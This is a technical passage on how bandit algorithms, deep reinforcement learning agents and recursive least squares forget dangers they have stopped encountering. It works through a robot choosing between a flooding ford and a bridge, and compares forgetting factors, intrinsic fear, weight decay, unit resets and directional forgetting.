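The loss is usually much larger than the minimum, because one trial rarely reduces the bonus enough to prevent another soon after. At the ford, rewards run from −100 to +1, so B is 101. With ξ = 1/2, the value Garivier and Moulines used in their simulations, the bonus after one trial is 178. If both means stay near their true values, the ford and the bridge have equal scores only when the ford gets about 98 of every 500 crossings. The fleet would then enter the ford about 19,600 times and meet nearly 2,000 floods. UCB without forgetting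 would send it there about 600 times.

Rarer and larger disasters make this worse. If floods were ten times as rare and ten times as damaging, the ford's average payoff would hardly change, but B would be 1,001 and the ford would get about 230 of every 500 crossings. The formula calls for more trials when the range of rewards is wider, whether the extreme results are gains or losses.

Discounting leads to the same behaviour, but without a sudden cut-off. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.99, Garivier and Moulines' bonus for discounted UCB is about 3/√N, where N is the option's discounted count. An option that has always given a reward of 0 then outscores one that always gives 1 once its count drops to about 5. A count of 39.5 takes around 200 idle rounds to fall that far. An optimistic agent would therefore never leave the option idle for the 500 steps in the earlier example.

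Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026), in *NCCL-BOT*, point out that the gaps between plain UCB's trials of a neglected option grow by a constant factor. If it tries the option in rounds 1,000 and 2,000, the next trial comes in about round 4,000. With a fixed window or forgetting factor, the gaps stop growing. Russac and colleagues compare the guarantees. In a fixed problem, standard methods limit the trials of an inferior option to the order of log T, where T is the number of rounds. In a problem with abrupt changes, forgetting methods limit them to the order of √(number of changes × T). For 100,000 rounds and four changes, these limits are about 12 and 632, ignoring constant factors.

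The agent loses reward even if nothing ever changes. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB has high worst-case regret, partly by using a fixed problem in which the best option is only slightly better than the rest. They show that whenever the algorithm chooses the best option, it must have chosen inferior ones for a fixed fraction of the preceding window. Otherwise an inferior option would still have the larger bonus.

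In many applications this is a reasonable tradeoff. Shteingart and colleagues, at NVIDIA, used bandits to choose how groups of processors exchange data, and measured loss as the extra time taken compared with the fastest method. With fixed conditions, discounting raised the loss of one algorithm from 0.93% to 1.07%. When the fastest and slowest methods swapped places halfway through a test, discounting cut the same algorithm's loss from 31.6% to 6.0%. However, the runs lasted only 100 steps, so they provide little evidence of how the trials accumulate over years, and a bad choice in this application could only waste some time.

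A designer can also limit the optimism. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) describes a version that leaves an idle option's mean unchanged and lets the spread of its random draws grow up to a set maximum. The mean therefore still affects how often the agent tries the option. If, at maximum spread, the mean is 2.5 standard deviations below a favourite whose value is well known, a draw beats the favourite in about 0.6% of rounds. At four standard deviations, this falls to about 0.003%. This agent tests the worst options least, whereas a shared window forces an agent to try every option, however bad its record was.

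In some environments an agent can do without such trials. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, study options whose values can stay the same or fall but never rise. Their algorithm averages an option's last result, its last two, its last three and so on, back to the first. It adds a margin for noise to each average and uses the lowest total as the option's score. Because values never rise, the average of an option's past values can't be lower than its next value, so each total is very likely an upper limit on that next value. The algorithm can therefore leave a bad option alone without missing anything. If values can rise, past results no longer provide such a limit, and Seznec and colleagues note that score-based methods then need forgetting, random exploration or a test for changes.

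Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that forced trials are also unnecessary if all options change together, because the agent can then detect the change through the option it is already using. Neither condition holds at the ford. A dam would raise the ford's value from −9.1 to +1, while the bridge would still yield 0.

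## Why neural networks forget dangers they have learned to avoid

So far the robot has kept a separate record for each route, and any forgetting came from a rule that a designer chose. Separate records don't work when the states are camera images or exact positions, because almost every state is new. Deep reinforcement learning replaces these records with a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable weights that computes value estimates from a description of the state. All states share these weights, so the network can estimate values for states the robot has never encountered. Because the weights are shared, the network can also lose the value of the ford while the robot is learning about something else. This loss is called interference, and it can happen without a forgetting rule.

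### How learning about one route changes another

When a robot with a table crosses the bridge, it updates only the bridge's entry. When a robot with a network does so, training moves every weight that contributed to the error. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, derive the side effect on any other state x. For a small step, and ignoring a constant factor, it is

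change in the estimate at x = α × error at the visited state × overlap

The overlap measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. Formally, it is the dot product of their gradients, which list how strongly each weight affects each estimate. In a table, the overlap between two different states is zero, so a state's entry stays the same when the agent doesn't visit that state. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about states it hasn't visited.

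A model with two weights is enough to show the damage. Suppose the robot values a route by adding one weight if the route is a shortcut and another if it goes through water. The bridge has neither feature, so its value is 0. Both weights start at 0, and the robot learns that the ford, a shortcut through water, is worth −9.1. The data don't show which feature makes the ford bad, so training changes both weights equally and each ends at −4.55.

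The robot then stops using the ford and finds several dry shortcuts elsewhere in town, each worth +5. Training on these raises the shortcut weight to 5 and leaves the water weight alone. The estimate for the ford is now

5 − 4.55 = +0.45

which is better than the bridge. The robot drives back into the river without any new evidence about the ford.

The model could represent both facts. With a shortcut weight of 5 and a water weight of −14.1, it would assign values of +5 to dry shortcuts and −9.1 to the ford. Training would have produced those weights if the data had still included some of the old crossings.

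Designers can also try to reduce the overlap. Lan and colleagues show that activating only a few of the network's units for each state works in a linear model with fixed features, but is not enough in a deeper network, where training also changes the features. They designed units whose output and slope are both close to zero for most inputs. When agents could store very little past experience, those with these units did as well as ordinary ones or better, in tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari games.

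### The avoidance loop

A successful agent produces the very data that make this loss likely:

1. The agent meets a danger several times, and training lowers the estimates of the actions that lead there.
2. The agent avoids the danger, so its new experience no longer includes it.
3. The old encounters make up less and less of the training data.
4. Training on other states keeps moving the shared weights, and almost nothing in the data corrects the estimate of the danger when it drifts.
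5. If the estimate rises above those of the alternatives, the agent returns to the danger, suffers the loss and starts again at step 1.

Step 3 depends on how the agent stores its experience. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, saves its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The buffer usually keeps only the most recent steps, so a buffer that holds a million steps drops the last encounter with the danger a million steps later, however large the penalty was.

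Storing every experience only delays forgetting. If an agent records 1,000 dangerous steps and adds no more, they make up 0.1% of its history after one million steps but 0.001% after 100 million. With random batches of 32 steps, a dangerous step appears in about one batch in 31 at first and one in 3,125 later. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that catastrophic forgetting occurs whether an agent trains on each experience as it arrives, on a recent window or on its whole history.

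A network's weights still encode the value after the data drop out, whereas the windowed bandit in the previous section loses it immediately. The weights change only when the network makes errors on other data. Such errors rarely stop, even in a fixed environment, because rewards vary and the Q-learning target includes the network's own changing estimate of the next state. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another source of change within a single task, where the agent may have to learn several skills in turn and can forget one while learning another.

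The agent's estimate of the danger can drift in either direction. As with the hot stove effect, the agent doesn't notice an error that makes the danger look worse, but an error that makes it look attractive leads to another accident.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues first described the problem in 2016 and built a task called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate it. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to the new height, which increases towards the right. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. The player can solve the task with a simple rule, moving right when below some height and left when above it.

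A standard DQN with 128 hidden units soon learned a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, it began moving right every turn, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which increases with height everywhere short of the edge, so once an agent has lost its examples of falling, those that remain favor climbing.

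The DQN failed in a similar way in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into dropping it at a constant rate. Forgetting may not have been the only cause, because earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning with neural networks can oscillate or diverge for other reasons. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) also found that penalties alone failed to prevent catastrophes in Atari games. They attributed this to the agent forgetting that the actions it had learned to avoid were bad.

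Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear, which adds a second network with its own store of examples. This network, the fear model, learns to predict whether a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent saves the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. Half of every batch the fear model trains on comes from the danger buffer, however long ago the agent last visited those states. The danger buffer can keep every example because catastrophes are rare.

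The prediction F, a number between 0 and 1, then changes the target towards which the DQN moves its estimates:

new target = usual target − μ × F(next state)

The fear factor μ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero early in training. The designer only has to supply a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

Sampling the two buffers equally also makes the fear model overestimate danger. Suppose danger states make up 1% of all recorded states, and one kind of state has led to catastrophe once in 100 visits. That kind of state makes up the same share of each buffer, so a well-trained fear model gives it a score of 0.5 instead of 0.01.

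A penalty of this kind could make the agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the best policy is in a danger state at any time. An agent that finds the best policy for the altered rewards then has an average true reward of at least

best possible average − μ × p

Fear penalties would lower the original best policy's score by at most μ × p. The best policy under the altered rewards must score at least as well as the original policy does under them. Its true reward is at least as high as that score, because the penalties only subtract from it, so it loses at most μ × p compared with the original policy. In the Atari experiments μ was 0.5, so with p at 1% the agent would lose at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker μ was 40, and the bound guarantees nothing once p reaches 2.5%.

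The theorem assumes an accurate fear model. Lipton and colleagues also proved that the extra loss from an imperfect one shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Both results limit how much fear can reduce the agent's performance, but neither shows that a real network will avoid danger.

In the experiments, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, intrinsic fear worked well only after the researchers increased k from 5 steps to 20. With k at 5, some fear models signaled danger exactly five steps before the pole fell, too late for the agent to recover.

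Results were mixed on the Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear increased the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored, so intrinsic fear must have helped the agent learn to play rather than remember what it had learned. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have traded lives for points.

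They also tried the simpler remedy of training the ordinary DQN on catastrophic states more often than they occurred in the data, and found no improvement. This should have helped if missing data were the whole problem. One possible reason it didn't is that the replayed data marked only the last step of each catastrophe as bad, whereas the fear model labels the steps leading up to it. The trouble with short warnings in Cart-Pole fits this explanation. Intrinsic fear may therefore work largely because it warns the agent early, and the experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of a lasting memory.

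The lasting memory also has a drawback. Because nothing leaves the danger buffer, a robot with this design would still treat the ford in the town with the dam as dangerous after the crossing became safe.

### Evidence from current systems

Replay buffers in current systems still hold only the most recent experience. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four angles, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. They compared PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates; SAC, which keeps a replay buffer of a million steps; and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside that model.

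With PPO and Drama, success at the first angle collapsed as soon as training on the second began. With SAC, it held until about step 1,250,000. SAC's buffer had filled at step 1,000,000, and by then half of its data from the first angle had been replaced. When Nolle and colleagues mixed all four angles throughout training, the agents did about as well on each angle as agents trained on that angle alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, as the two-weight model did for both of its facts. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced PPO's forgetting only slightly.

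A larger buffer is not always better, though. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small buffers made forgetting severe and unstable in Q-learning, but that intermediate sizes gave the best results for both forgetting and performance.

Agents can also get worse at respecting safety constraints. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm perform a series of household tasks near a coffee mug, with a penalty for tipping the mug. The task changed every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stayed the same. Under CPO, an algorithm designed to respect such constraints, violations jumped when the arm switched from a faucet to a button, and again when it returned to the button later in the series.

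The first jump may not be due to forgetting, because the arm had never practised pressing the button with a mug nearby. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had practised this. Other safe algorithms forgot the constraint less drastically, but two of them completed only 12% and 1% of their tasks, so a low number of accidents is weak evidence that they remembered it.

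In both studies the researchers changed the task, but in the avoidance loop the agent's own caution removes the danger from the data. Engineers who train safety predictors now plan for this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall in the next few moments. The researchers keep falls in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every batch from it, much as Lipton and colleagues did, because falls become rare as the robot improves and the predictor could otherwise forget how they happen. Their tests show that the complete system reduces falls under disturbances, but not how much of the reduction is due to the separate buffer.

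Other designs do not fill this gap in the training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a safe policy fills the buffer with safe actions, so a safety critic trained on that buffer rarely encounters the riskier actions it will later have to evaluate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), the learning algorithm deliberately drops older episodes from the data it uses to estimate the constraints.

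Lipton and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to a danger in an unchanging world, but none of these studies does so for a current agent. In a related experiment, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface with constant friction (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. They conclude that the agent had forgotten its good policy and had also lost plasticity, the ability to learn, so it could not find a good policy again. Two common treatments for lost plasticity, weight decay and resets, can cause disuse forgetting.

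### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. In the version that Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, analyse, the update is

new weight = weight − α × (gradient + d × weight)

where d is the strength of the decay and the gradient is the change that the training data call for. Weights in regular use settle where the two forces balance. If the gradient is zero, only the decay is left, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − αd.

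Many networks use units that output zero unless their input is positive, and training sends no gradient through a unit while its output is zero. A unit that responds only to a danger, such as water for a robot, therefore gets no gradient once the robot avoids that danger.

With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, an idle weight loses 0.003% per step. Its half-life is

ln 2 / (0.0003 × 0.1) = about 23,100 steps

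which is short for agents that train for millions of steps. If the signal passes through two idle weights in successive layers, its half-life is only about 11,600 steps.

Suppose the robot has learned both facts correctly, with a shortcut weight of 5 and a water weight of −14.1. Dry shortcuts keep the shortcut weight close to 5, but the water weight decays to −5 after about 34,600 steps, and the ford then looks as good as the bridge. If the ford were worth −1,000, which is about 110 times as bad, this would take about 177,000 steps, only about five times as long.

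These figures apply to plain gradient descent and to optimisers that apply the decay separately from the gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. If the decay is part of the gradient, Adam enlarges even very weak decay to a full step. Once Adam's record of earlier gradients has faded, an idle weight shrinks by about the step size, α, at each step. With α = 0.0003, a weight of 0.05 then reaches zero in fewer than 200 steps.

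Designers accept this because large weights slow later learning. In a series of image-recognition tasks, Dohare and colleagues found that a network with a penalty on large weights was still improving after 5,000 tasks, while ordinary networks had deteriorated badly by the 2,000th. On the walking task, though, a penalty strong enough on its own to prevent the collapse also kept the ant from finding better ways to walk.

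### Resets of little-used units

Resets act more abruptly. Some systems reset the whole network and retrain it from the replay buffer, so it completely forgets any danger that is no longer in the buffer. Targeted methods instead score each unit and reset only those that seem to contribute little. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this confines the reset to parts of the network that have probably lost plasticity, but requires extra computation and memory. Whether the ford's value survives depends on how the method measures a unit's contribution.

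Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, updates the score of each unit at every step:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × total size of outgoing weights

At regular intervals, it resets the unit with the lowest utility in each layer, excluding units it has reset recently. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. In one network with 512 units in the last layer, it reset about one of those units every 200 updates.

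Suppose a unit has an output of 1 near water and an outgoing weight of −14.1. If the robot has lately seen nothing but water, the unit's utility is 14.1. Once the robot stays away, the output is 0 and the utility falls by 1% per step. After about 560 steps, it is lower than the utility of a routine unit with an output of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The outgoing weight still encodes how bad the ford is, but the formula multiplies it by an output of zero. If the ford were worth −1,000, the utility would take about 990 steps to fall that low.

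When the unit's turn comes, the reset removes the −14.1, which raises the estimate for the ford from −9.1 to +5. The reset appears harmless because it changes none of the estimates for the robot's current routes.

Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only how important a unit is for current data and that their method does not address forgetting. Their main tests would not have revealed forgetting, because earlier tasks rarely came back.

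Later methods use other scores. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) compares them before introducing a new one. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each score to a unit that responds only to a danger the agent now avoids.

| Method | What it measures | What it does to low scorers | Effect on the danger unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Recent output × outgoing weights | Resets the lowest | Reset when its turn comes |
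| ReDo | Output in the current batch, relative to the layer | Resets all below a threshold | Reset at the next check |
| ReGraMa | Size of the gradient | Resets all below a threshold | Reset at the next check |
| Calibrated Partial Resets | Running average of the gradient's size | Moves them part of the way to a fresh start | Fades with each reset |

The choice between output and gradient scores matters for units in use, because a silent unit has neither output nor gradient and fails both tests. *PRIME* (2026) criticises output-based scores because they cannot distinguish an expendable unit from one that still receives a strong gradient. Gradient scores can also undervalue an active unit that already predicts well, since accurate predictions leave little error to correct. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the more basic objection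 that a unit counts as dormant only relative to the inputs used to check it. The same unit might respond strongly to inputs the agent has not met lately.

Partial resets give a silent unit more time before it is erased. If each reset moves the unit 10% of the way to its reset state, its outgoing weights halve after about seven resets, which amounts to weight decay aimed at the least-used units. McCutcheon and colleagues tested their method on a running ant-like robot for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. It was the only method with no collapse in its 15 runs. When they also counted smaller drops as collapses, every method with full resets collapsed in more than 40% of its runs, so full resets can endanger even skills that the agent is using. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for methods that move weights back towards their starting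 values. Cautious resets fail to restore plasticity, and aggressive ones erase useful knowledge.

Farias and Jozefiak's method comes closest to protecting rarely active units. It resets a unit only after the unit has been inactive for unusually long compared with its normal behavior. If a unit normally responds to a fraction q of examples, the chance that it stays inactive for n examples in a row is (1 − q)^n, and the method resets the unit once this chance falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a unit that responds to one example in 1,000 can stay inactive for about 4,600 examples before it is reset. A method that reset every unit after 1,000 inactive examples would have a 37% chance of resetting that unit in any given run of 1,000 examples, even though it was working normally.

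This could preserve the robot's habit of slowing down on an icy bridge if ice keeps returning at about the usual rate, but not the value it learned for the ford. If the water unit responded to one example in 20 while the robot was still crossing there, the method would reset it after about 90 examples without a response. The unit is silent because the robot has learned to stay away, but the test treats the silence as a sign that the unit has died.

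Dohare and colleagues suggest a long-term score that would also count how useful a unit was in the past. That could keep the water unit, but it would also keep units for dangers that no longer exist. In a network of fixed size, every unit kept this way leaves less room for new learning.

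## Forgetting only where new evidence arrives

Shared windows, discounting and resets of idle units all remove old evidence even when nothing new replaces it. Engineers in adaptive control, who build controllers that learn about a machine while running it, have worked on this problem since the 1980s. In their solution, the controller discards old evidence about a quantity only when it receives new evidence about the same quantity.

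### Recursive least squares

The standard learning method in adaptive control is recursive least squares (RLS). It assumes that each measurement y is a weighted sum of known inputs:

y = φ₁θ₁ + φ₂θ₂ + … = φθ

The inputs form a row of numbers φ, called the regressor, and the weights θ are the unknown parameters. In the previous section's two-weight model, these are the shortcut weight and the water weight. A crossing of the ford has φ = (1, 1), and a dry shortcut has φ = (1, 0).

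RLS looks for the parameters that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible, after multiplying an error from m steps ago by λ^m. It doesn't need to store the old data. As Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, explain, it is enough to keep the current estimate θ and a square table R, the information matrix, and to update both at every step:

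R ← λR + φᵀφ

θ ← θ + R⁻¹φᵀ × (y − φθ)

Here φᵀφ is the table of all products of two inputs. R measures how much evidence the learner has about each parameter and about each combination of parameters, such as their sum, which engineers call a direction. Its inverse, the covariance matrix, measures uncertainty. It also acts as the step size, so the less evidence the learner has about a direction, the further a new error moves the estimate in that direction.

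If each option has its own parameter, with φ = (1, 0) for the bridge and (0, 1) for the ford, R contains only the discounted counts of the two options, and RLS is the same as the discounting rule for bandits. R is more useful when options share parameters. After 100 crossings of the ford, the robot has strong evidence about the sum of the shortcut and water weights but almost none about their difference. When dry shortcuts then raise the shortcut weight from −4.55 to 5, RLS lowers the water weight to about −14.1, so the ford keeps its value of −9.1. Ordinary gradient training did not change the water weight, so the ford's value rose to +0.45.

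This protection takes a lot of memory because R has n² entries for n parameters. For a network with a million weights, R would have a trillion entries.

### Persistent excitation and covariance windup

Without discounting, RLS only accumulates information and eventually reacts too slowly to follow changes. Goel and colleagues report that engineers typically choose a forgetting factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. A factor below 1 removes some information at every step, so new data must keep replacing it in every direction.

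Data that do this are persistently exciting. Formally, there must be a number of steps N and an amount α > 0 such that, for every starting step k,

φₖᵀφₖ + … + φₖ₊ₙᵀφₖ₊ₙ ⪰ αI (with n = N)

where I is the identity matrix and ⪰ means that the left side contains at least as much information as the right in every direction. The same N and α must work for every k, so a rich burst of data at the start isn't enough.

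A robot that avoids the ford can't meet this condition. If only a crossing provides information about the ford, the robot would have to cross at least once in every N + 1 days. Goel and colleagues show that whenever λ is below 1, the information stays between two positive limits if and only if the data are persistently exciting.

Suppose the robot has 100 units of information about each route, worth 100 crossings each, and then uses only the bridge for 200 days with λ = 0.95. Its information is then

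bridge: 100 × 0.95^200 + (1 − 0.95^200) / 0.05 = 20.0

ford: 100 × 0.95^200 = 0.0035

On the next crossing of the ford, the information becomes 0.95 × 0.0035 + 1 = 1.0033, and the step size is 1/1.0033. A prediction error of 1 therefore moves the estimate by 0.997.

Engineers call this covariance windup, because the uncertainty keeps growing while no data arrive. Here the ford's entry in R⁻¹ rises from 0.01 to 285. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues, the input was a mixture of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and then a constant. With λ = 0.9, the information in one direction fell to zero after the input became constant.

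The loss is hard to notice from the controller's performance. Goel and colleagues also proved that, for fixed parameters and noise-free data, the prediction errors shrink to zero whether or not the data are persistently exciting. So the robot can predict its bridge crossings perfectly while losing its evidence about the ford.

A simple precaution is to stop updating when the data contain little information. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026) describes this for a power grid, where useful disturbances are occasional. The estimator accepts only measurements that pass a test of how informative they are, and forgetting pauses in between. With λ = 0.95, the memory lasts about 19 accepted measurements, however long these take to arrive. This protects the estimates during quiet periods, but not when the data are one-sided. Each bridge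 crossing would pass the test because it is informative about the bridge, so the robot would still discount its evidence about the ford.

### Directional forgetting

Directional forgetting discounts only the directions that the new data inform. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, present a recent version whose name stands for "subspace of information forgetting". It has three steps:

1. Filter the data. The algorithm drops any part of the regressor whose size is below √ε, where ε is a small threshold set by the designer.
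2. Split the information matrix and discount one part. The part that the new data inform is R∥ = Rφᵀ(φRφᵀ)⁻¹φR, and the rest is R⊥ = R − R∥. The algorithm replaces R with λR∥ + R⊥.
3. Add the new information φᵀφ and correct the estimate, as in ordinary RLS.

In the example, a day on the bridge has φ = (1, 0). The split puts the 100 units about the bridge in R∥ and the 100 units about the ford in R⊥, so the robot has 96 units about the bridge and 100 about the ford after one day, and 20 and 100 after 200 days. The next ford crossing discounts the ford's information to 95 units and adds 1, so an error of 1 moves the estimate by 1/96, or 0.010, instead of 0.997.

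When each option has its own parameter, this is much like counting only that option's trials. The split also works for combinations of parameters. If the regressor is (1, 1) and both parameters start with 100 units of evidence, the algorithm discounts the evidence about their sum and keeps the evidence about their difference.

Lai and Bernstein proved, without assuming persistent excitation, that the information in every direction always stays at or above

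the smaller of ε / (1 − λ) and the lowest information at the start

This rules out unlimited windup, but the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.0001, the value Lai and Bernstein used in their simulation, the minimum is 0.002, less than the 0.0035 left by uniform forgetting. The ford keeps its 100 units because the bridge data contain nothing about it. Weak data about the ford would do more harm than none. An observation of the ford with φ = (0, 0.01) just passes the filter and adds 0.0001 units, but it triggers the full 5% discount. After 200 such observations, the ford's information would fall from 100 to 0.0055. A higher ε prevents this, but the learner then ignores weak evidence altogether.

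Lai and Bernstein also proved that when the parameters are fixed and the data have no noise, a small initial error in the estimates stays small. The guarantee that errors shrink to zero exponentially still requires persistent excitation, because no forgetting rule can supply missing evidence.

The researchers tested SIFt-RLS on four changing parameters with noisy data. For 400 steps the data were informative mainly about the first two parameters, and for the next 400 mainly about the other two. With λ = 0.5, SIFt-RLS tracked the parameters it had data on and barely changed its estimates of the others. Uniform forgetting produced large errors in the directions without data, even with slower forgetting (λ = 0.95). A method with a separate forgetting factor for each parameter did about as well as SIFt-RLS, but only when the researchers specified in advance which parameters the data would cover.

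Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues (2026), in *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control*, extend the idea to controllers for nonlinear systems. They first show why changing the overall speed of forgetting isn't enough. A rule that stops all forgetting when information in the weakest direction runs low preserves what is left there. But if data keep arriving in another direction, the information in that direction grows without limit, and the controller can no longer adapt to changes there.

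In one simulation, a controller had to identify an oscillating system from 28 candidate terms, only four of which belonged to the system. The reference path was varied enough to provide information in every direction for the first 100 seconds, then became simpler. At 250 seconds, the controller with directional forgetting still had usable information in all 28 directions, while the one with uniform forgetting had it in only ten.

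The method also includes a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero, to remove the false terms. The table shows the total parameter error after 500 seconds. A controller that had set every parameter to zero would have had an error of 2.55 at that point.

| Strength of the penalty | Directional forgetting | Uniform forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 2.17 |

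Directional forgetting has only a modest advantage over uniform forgetting when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes uniform forgetting lose most of what the model has learned, because little evidence is left to offset the penalty's pull towards zero. Weight decay has the same effect on idle weights in a neural network.

However, keeping the information does not fully protect the estimates. Ogri and colleagues found that with weaker penalties, the directional method's parameter error grew after the varied path ended, as small tracking and numerical errors built up in directions without data. Their guarantees also require that early data cover every direction, and that later data keep covering one fixed set of directions and contain nothing about the rest.

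### Restarting one option or all of them

Bandit designers face the same choice. When an algorithm detects a change, it can erase the record of only the option that changed or the records of all options. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) compares these local and global restarts in a single algorithm, GLR-klUCB, which combines a UCB method for rewards between 0 and 1 with a statistical test for changes.

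After each trial, the test cuts the option's record of n rewards at every possible point s. It checks whether two separate averages fit the record much better than one, by computing

s × kl(average before the cut, overall average) + (n − s) × kl(average after the cut, overall average)

where kl measures how different two probabilities are. The algorithm restarts if the largest result reaches a threshold. Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^1.5 / δ), where δ limits the chance of a false alarm. For example, with their setting of δ for 100,000 rounds, an option that gave a reward of 0 in 100 trials triggers a restart after only three rewards of 1.

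Suppose roadworks make the bridge slower and the test detects the drop. A local restart erases only the robot's record of the bridge. A global restart also erases the record of its 100 ford crossings, so the UCB rule makes it try the ford again and relearn about the floods. Global restarts make more sense if one cause tends to change many options. For example, a storm that damages the bridge may also have changed the riverbed, which would make the old record of the ford less reliable.

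Both versions also make forced trials of options that look bad. With A options and T rounds, the algorithm tries each option about once every A/α rounds, where

α = √(k × A × ln T / T)

and k is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with every restart. With two routes and 100,000 crossings, this means entering the ford about once in 132 crossings even if nothing ever changes. That makes roughly 760 crossings and 76 floods, at a cost of about 6,900 units. A local restart therefore saves the ford's record when the bridge changes, but it doesn't spare the robot from testing the ford.

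The proofs assume that changes are far enough apart for the algorithm to detect each one before the next. For global restarts, this applies to any two moments at which something changes. For local restarts, it applies only to successive changes of the same option, so two different options may change in quick succession. With global restarts, regret is at most of order

√(number of changes × A × T × ln T) / (size of the smallest change)²

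where simultaneous changes count as one and their size is that of the largest. The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance. The bound for local restarts is generally worse, by up to a factor of A if all options change equally often. Besson and colleagues stress that these are only upper limits, so they do not show that local restarts perform worse.

Neither global nor local restarts were clearly better in their simulations. When one of three options changed at a time, the average regret after 100,000 rounds was 1,420 with global restarts and 1,403 with local ones. When all three changed together, it was 989 with global restarts and 1,058 with local ones. In a large set of random problems with 20,000 rounds, global restarts did somewhat better, at 611 against 691. Cutting the forced trials to a tenth reduced these figures to 252 and 284, so the trials accounted for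 much of the loss. In all these problems, a bad trial loses at most 1, and an erased record can be rebuilt with little loss. The similar results are therefore weak evidence about options such as the ford, where the robot might have to live through several floods to relearn what it knew.

### Outdated values in directions without data

Selective forgetting also preserves values that have become wrong. The robot in the town with the dam keeps all 100 units of evidence for a danger that no longer exists. The same thing happened in Lai and Bernstein's simulation. While the data covered the last two parameters, the true value of the first went through more than three full cycles, but the algorithm's estimate of it barely moved.

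None of the RLS rules changes the ford's estimated value while the robot stays on the bridge, but they differ in how quickly that value changes once the robot has to use the ford again. The table continues the example after 200 days on the bridge and shows how many dry crossings in a row would raise the ford's estimated value from −9.1 to above 0. The last column gives the chance of such a run if the ford still floods one time in ten.

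| Rule | Information left about the ford | Dry crossings needed | Chance if floods continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 0.0035 | 1 | 90% |
| Uniform forgetting with a minimum of 2 units | 2.0 | 15 | 21% |
| Directional forgetting, with a factor of 0.99 while no data arrive | 13.4 | 39 | 1.6% |
| Directional forgetting | 100 | 75 | 0.04% |

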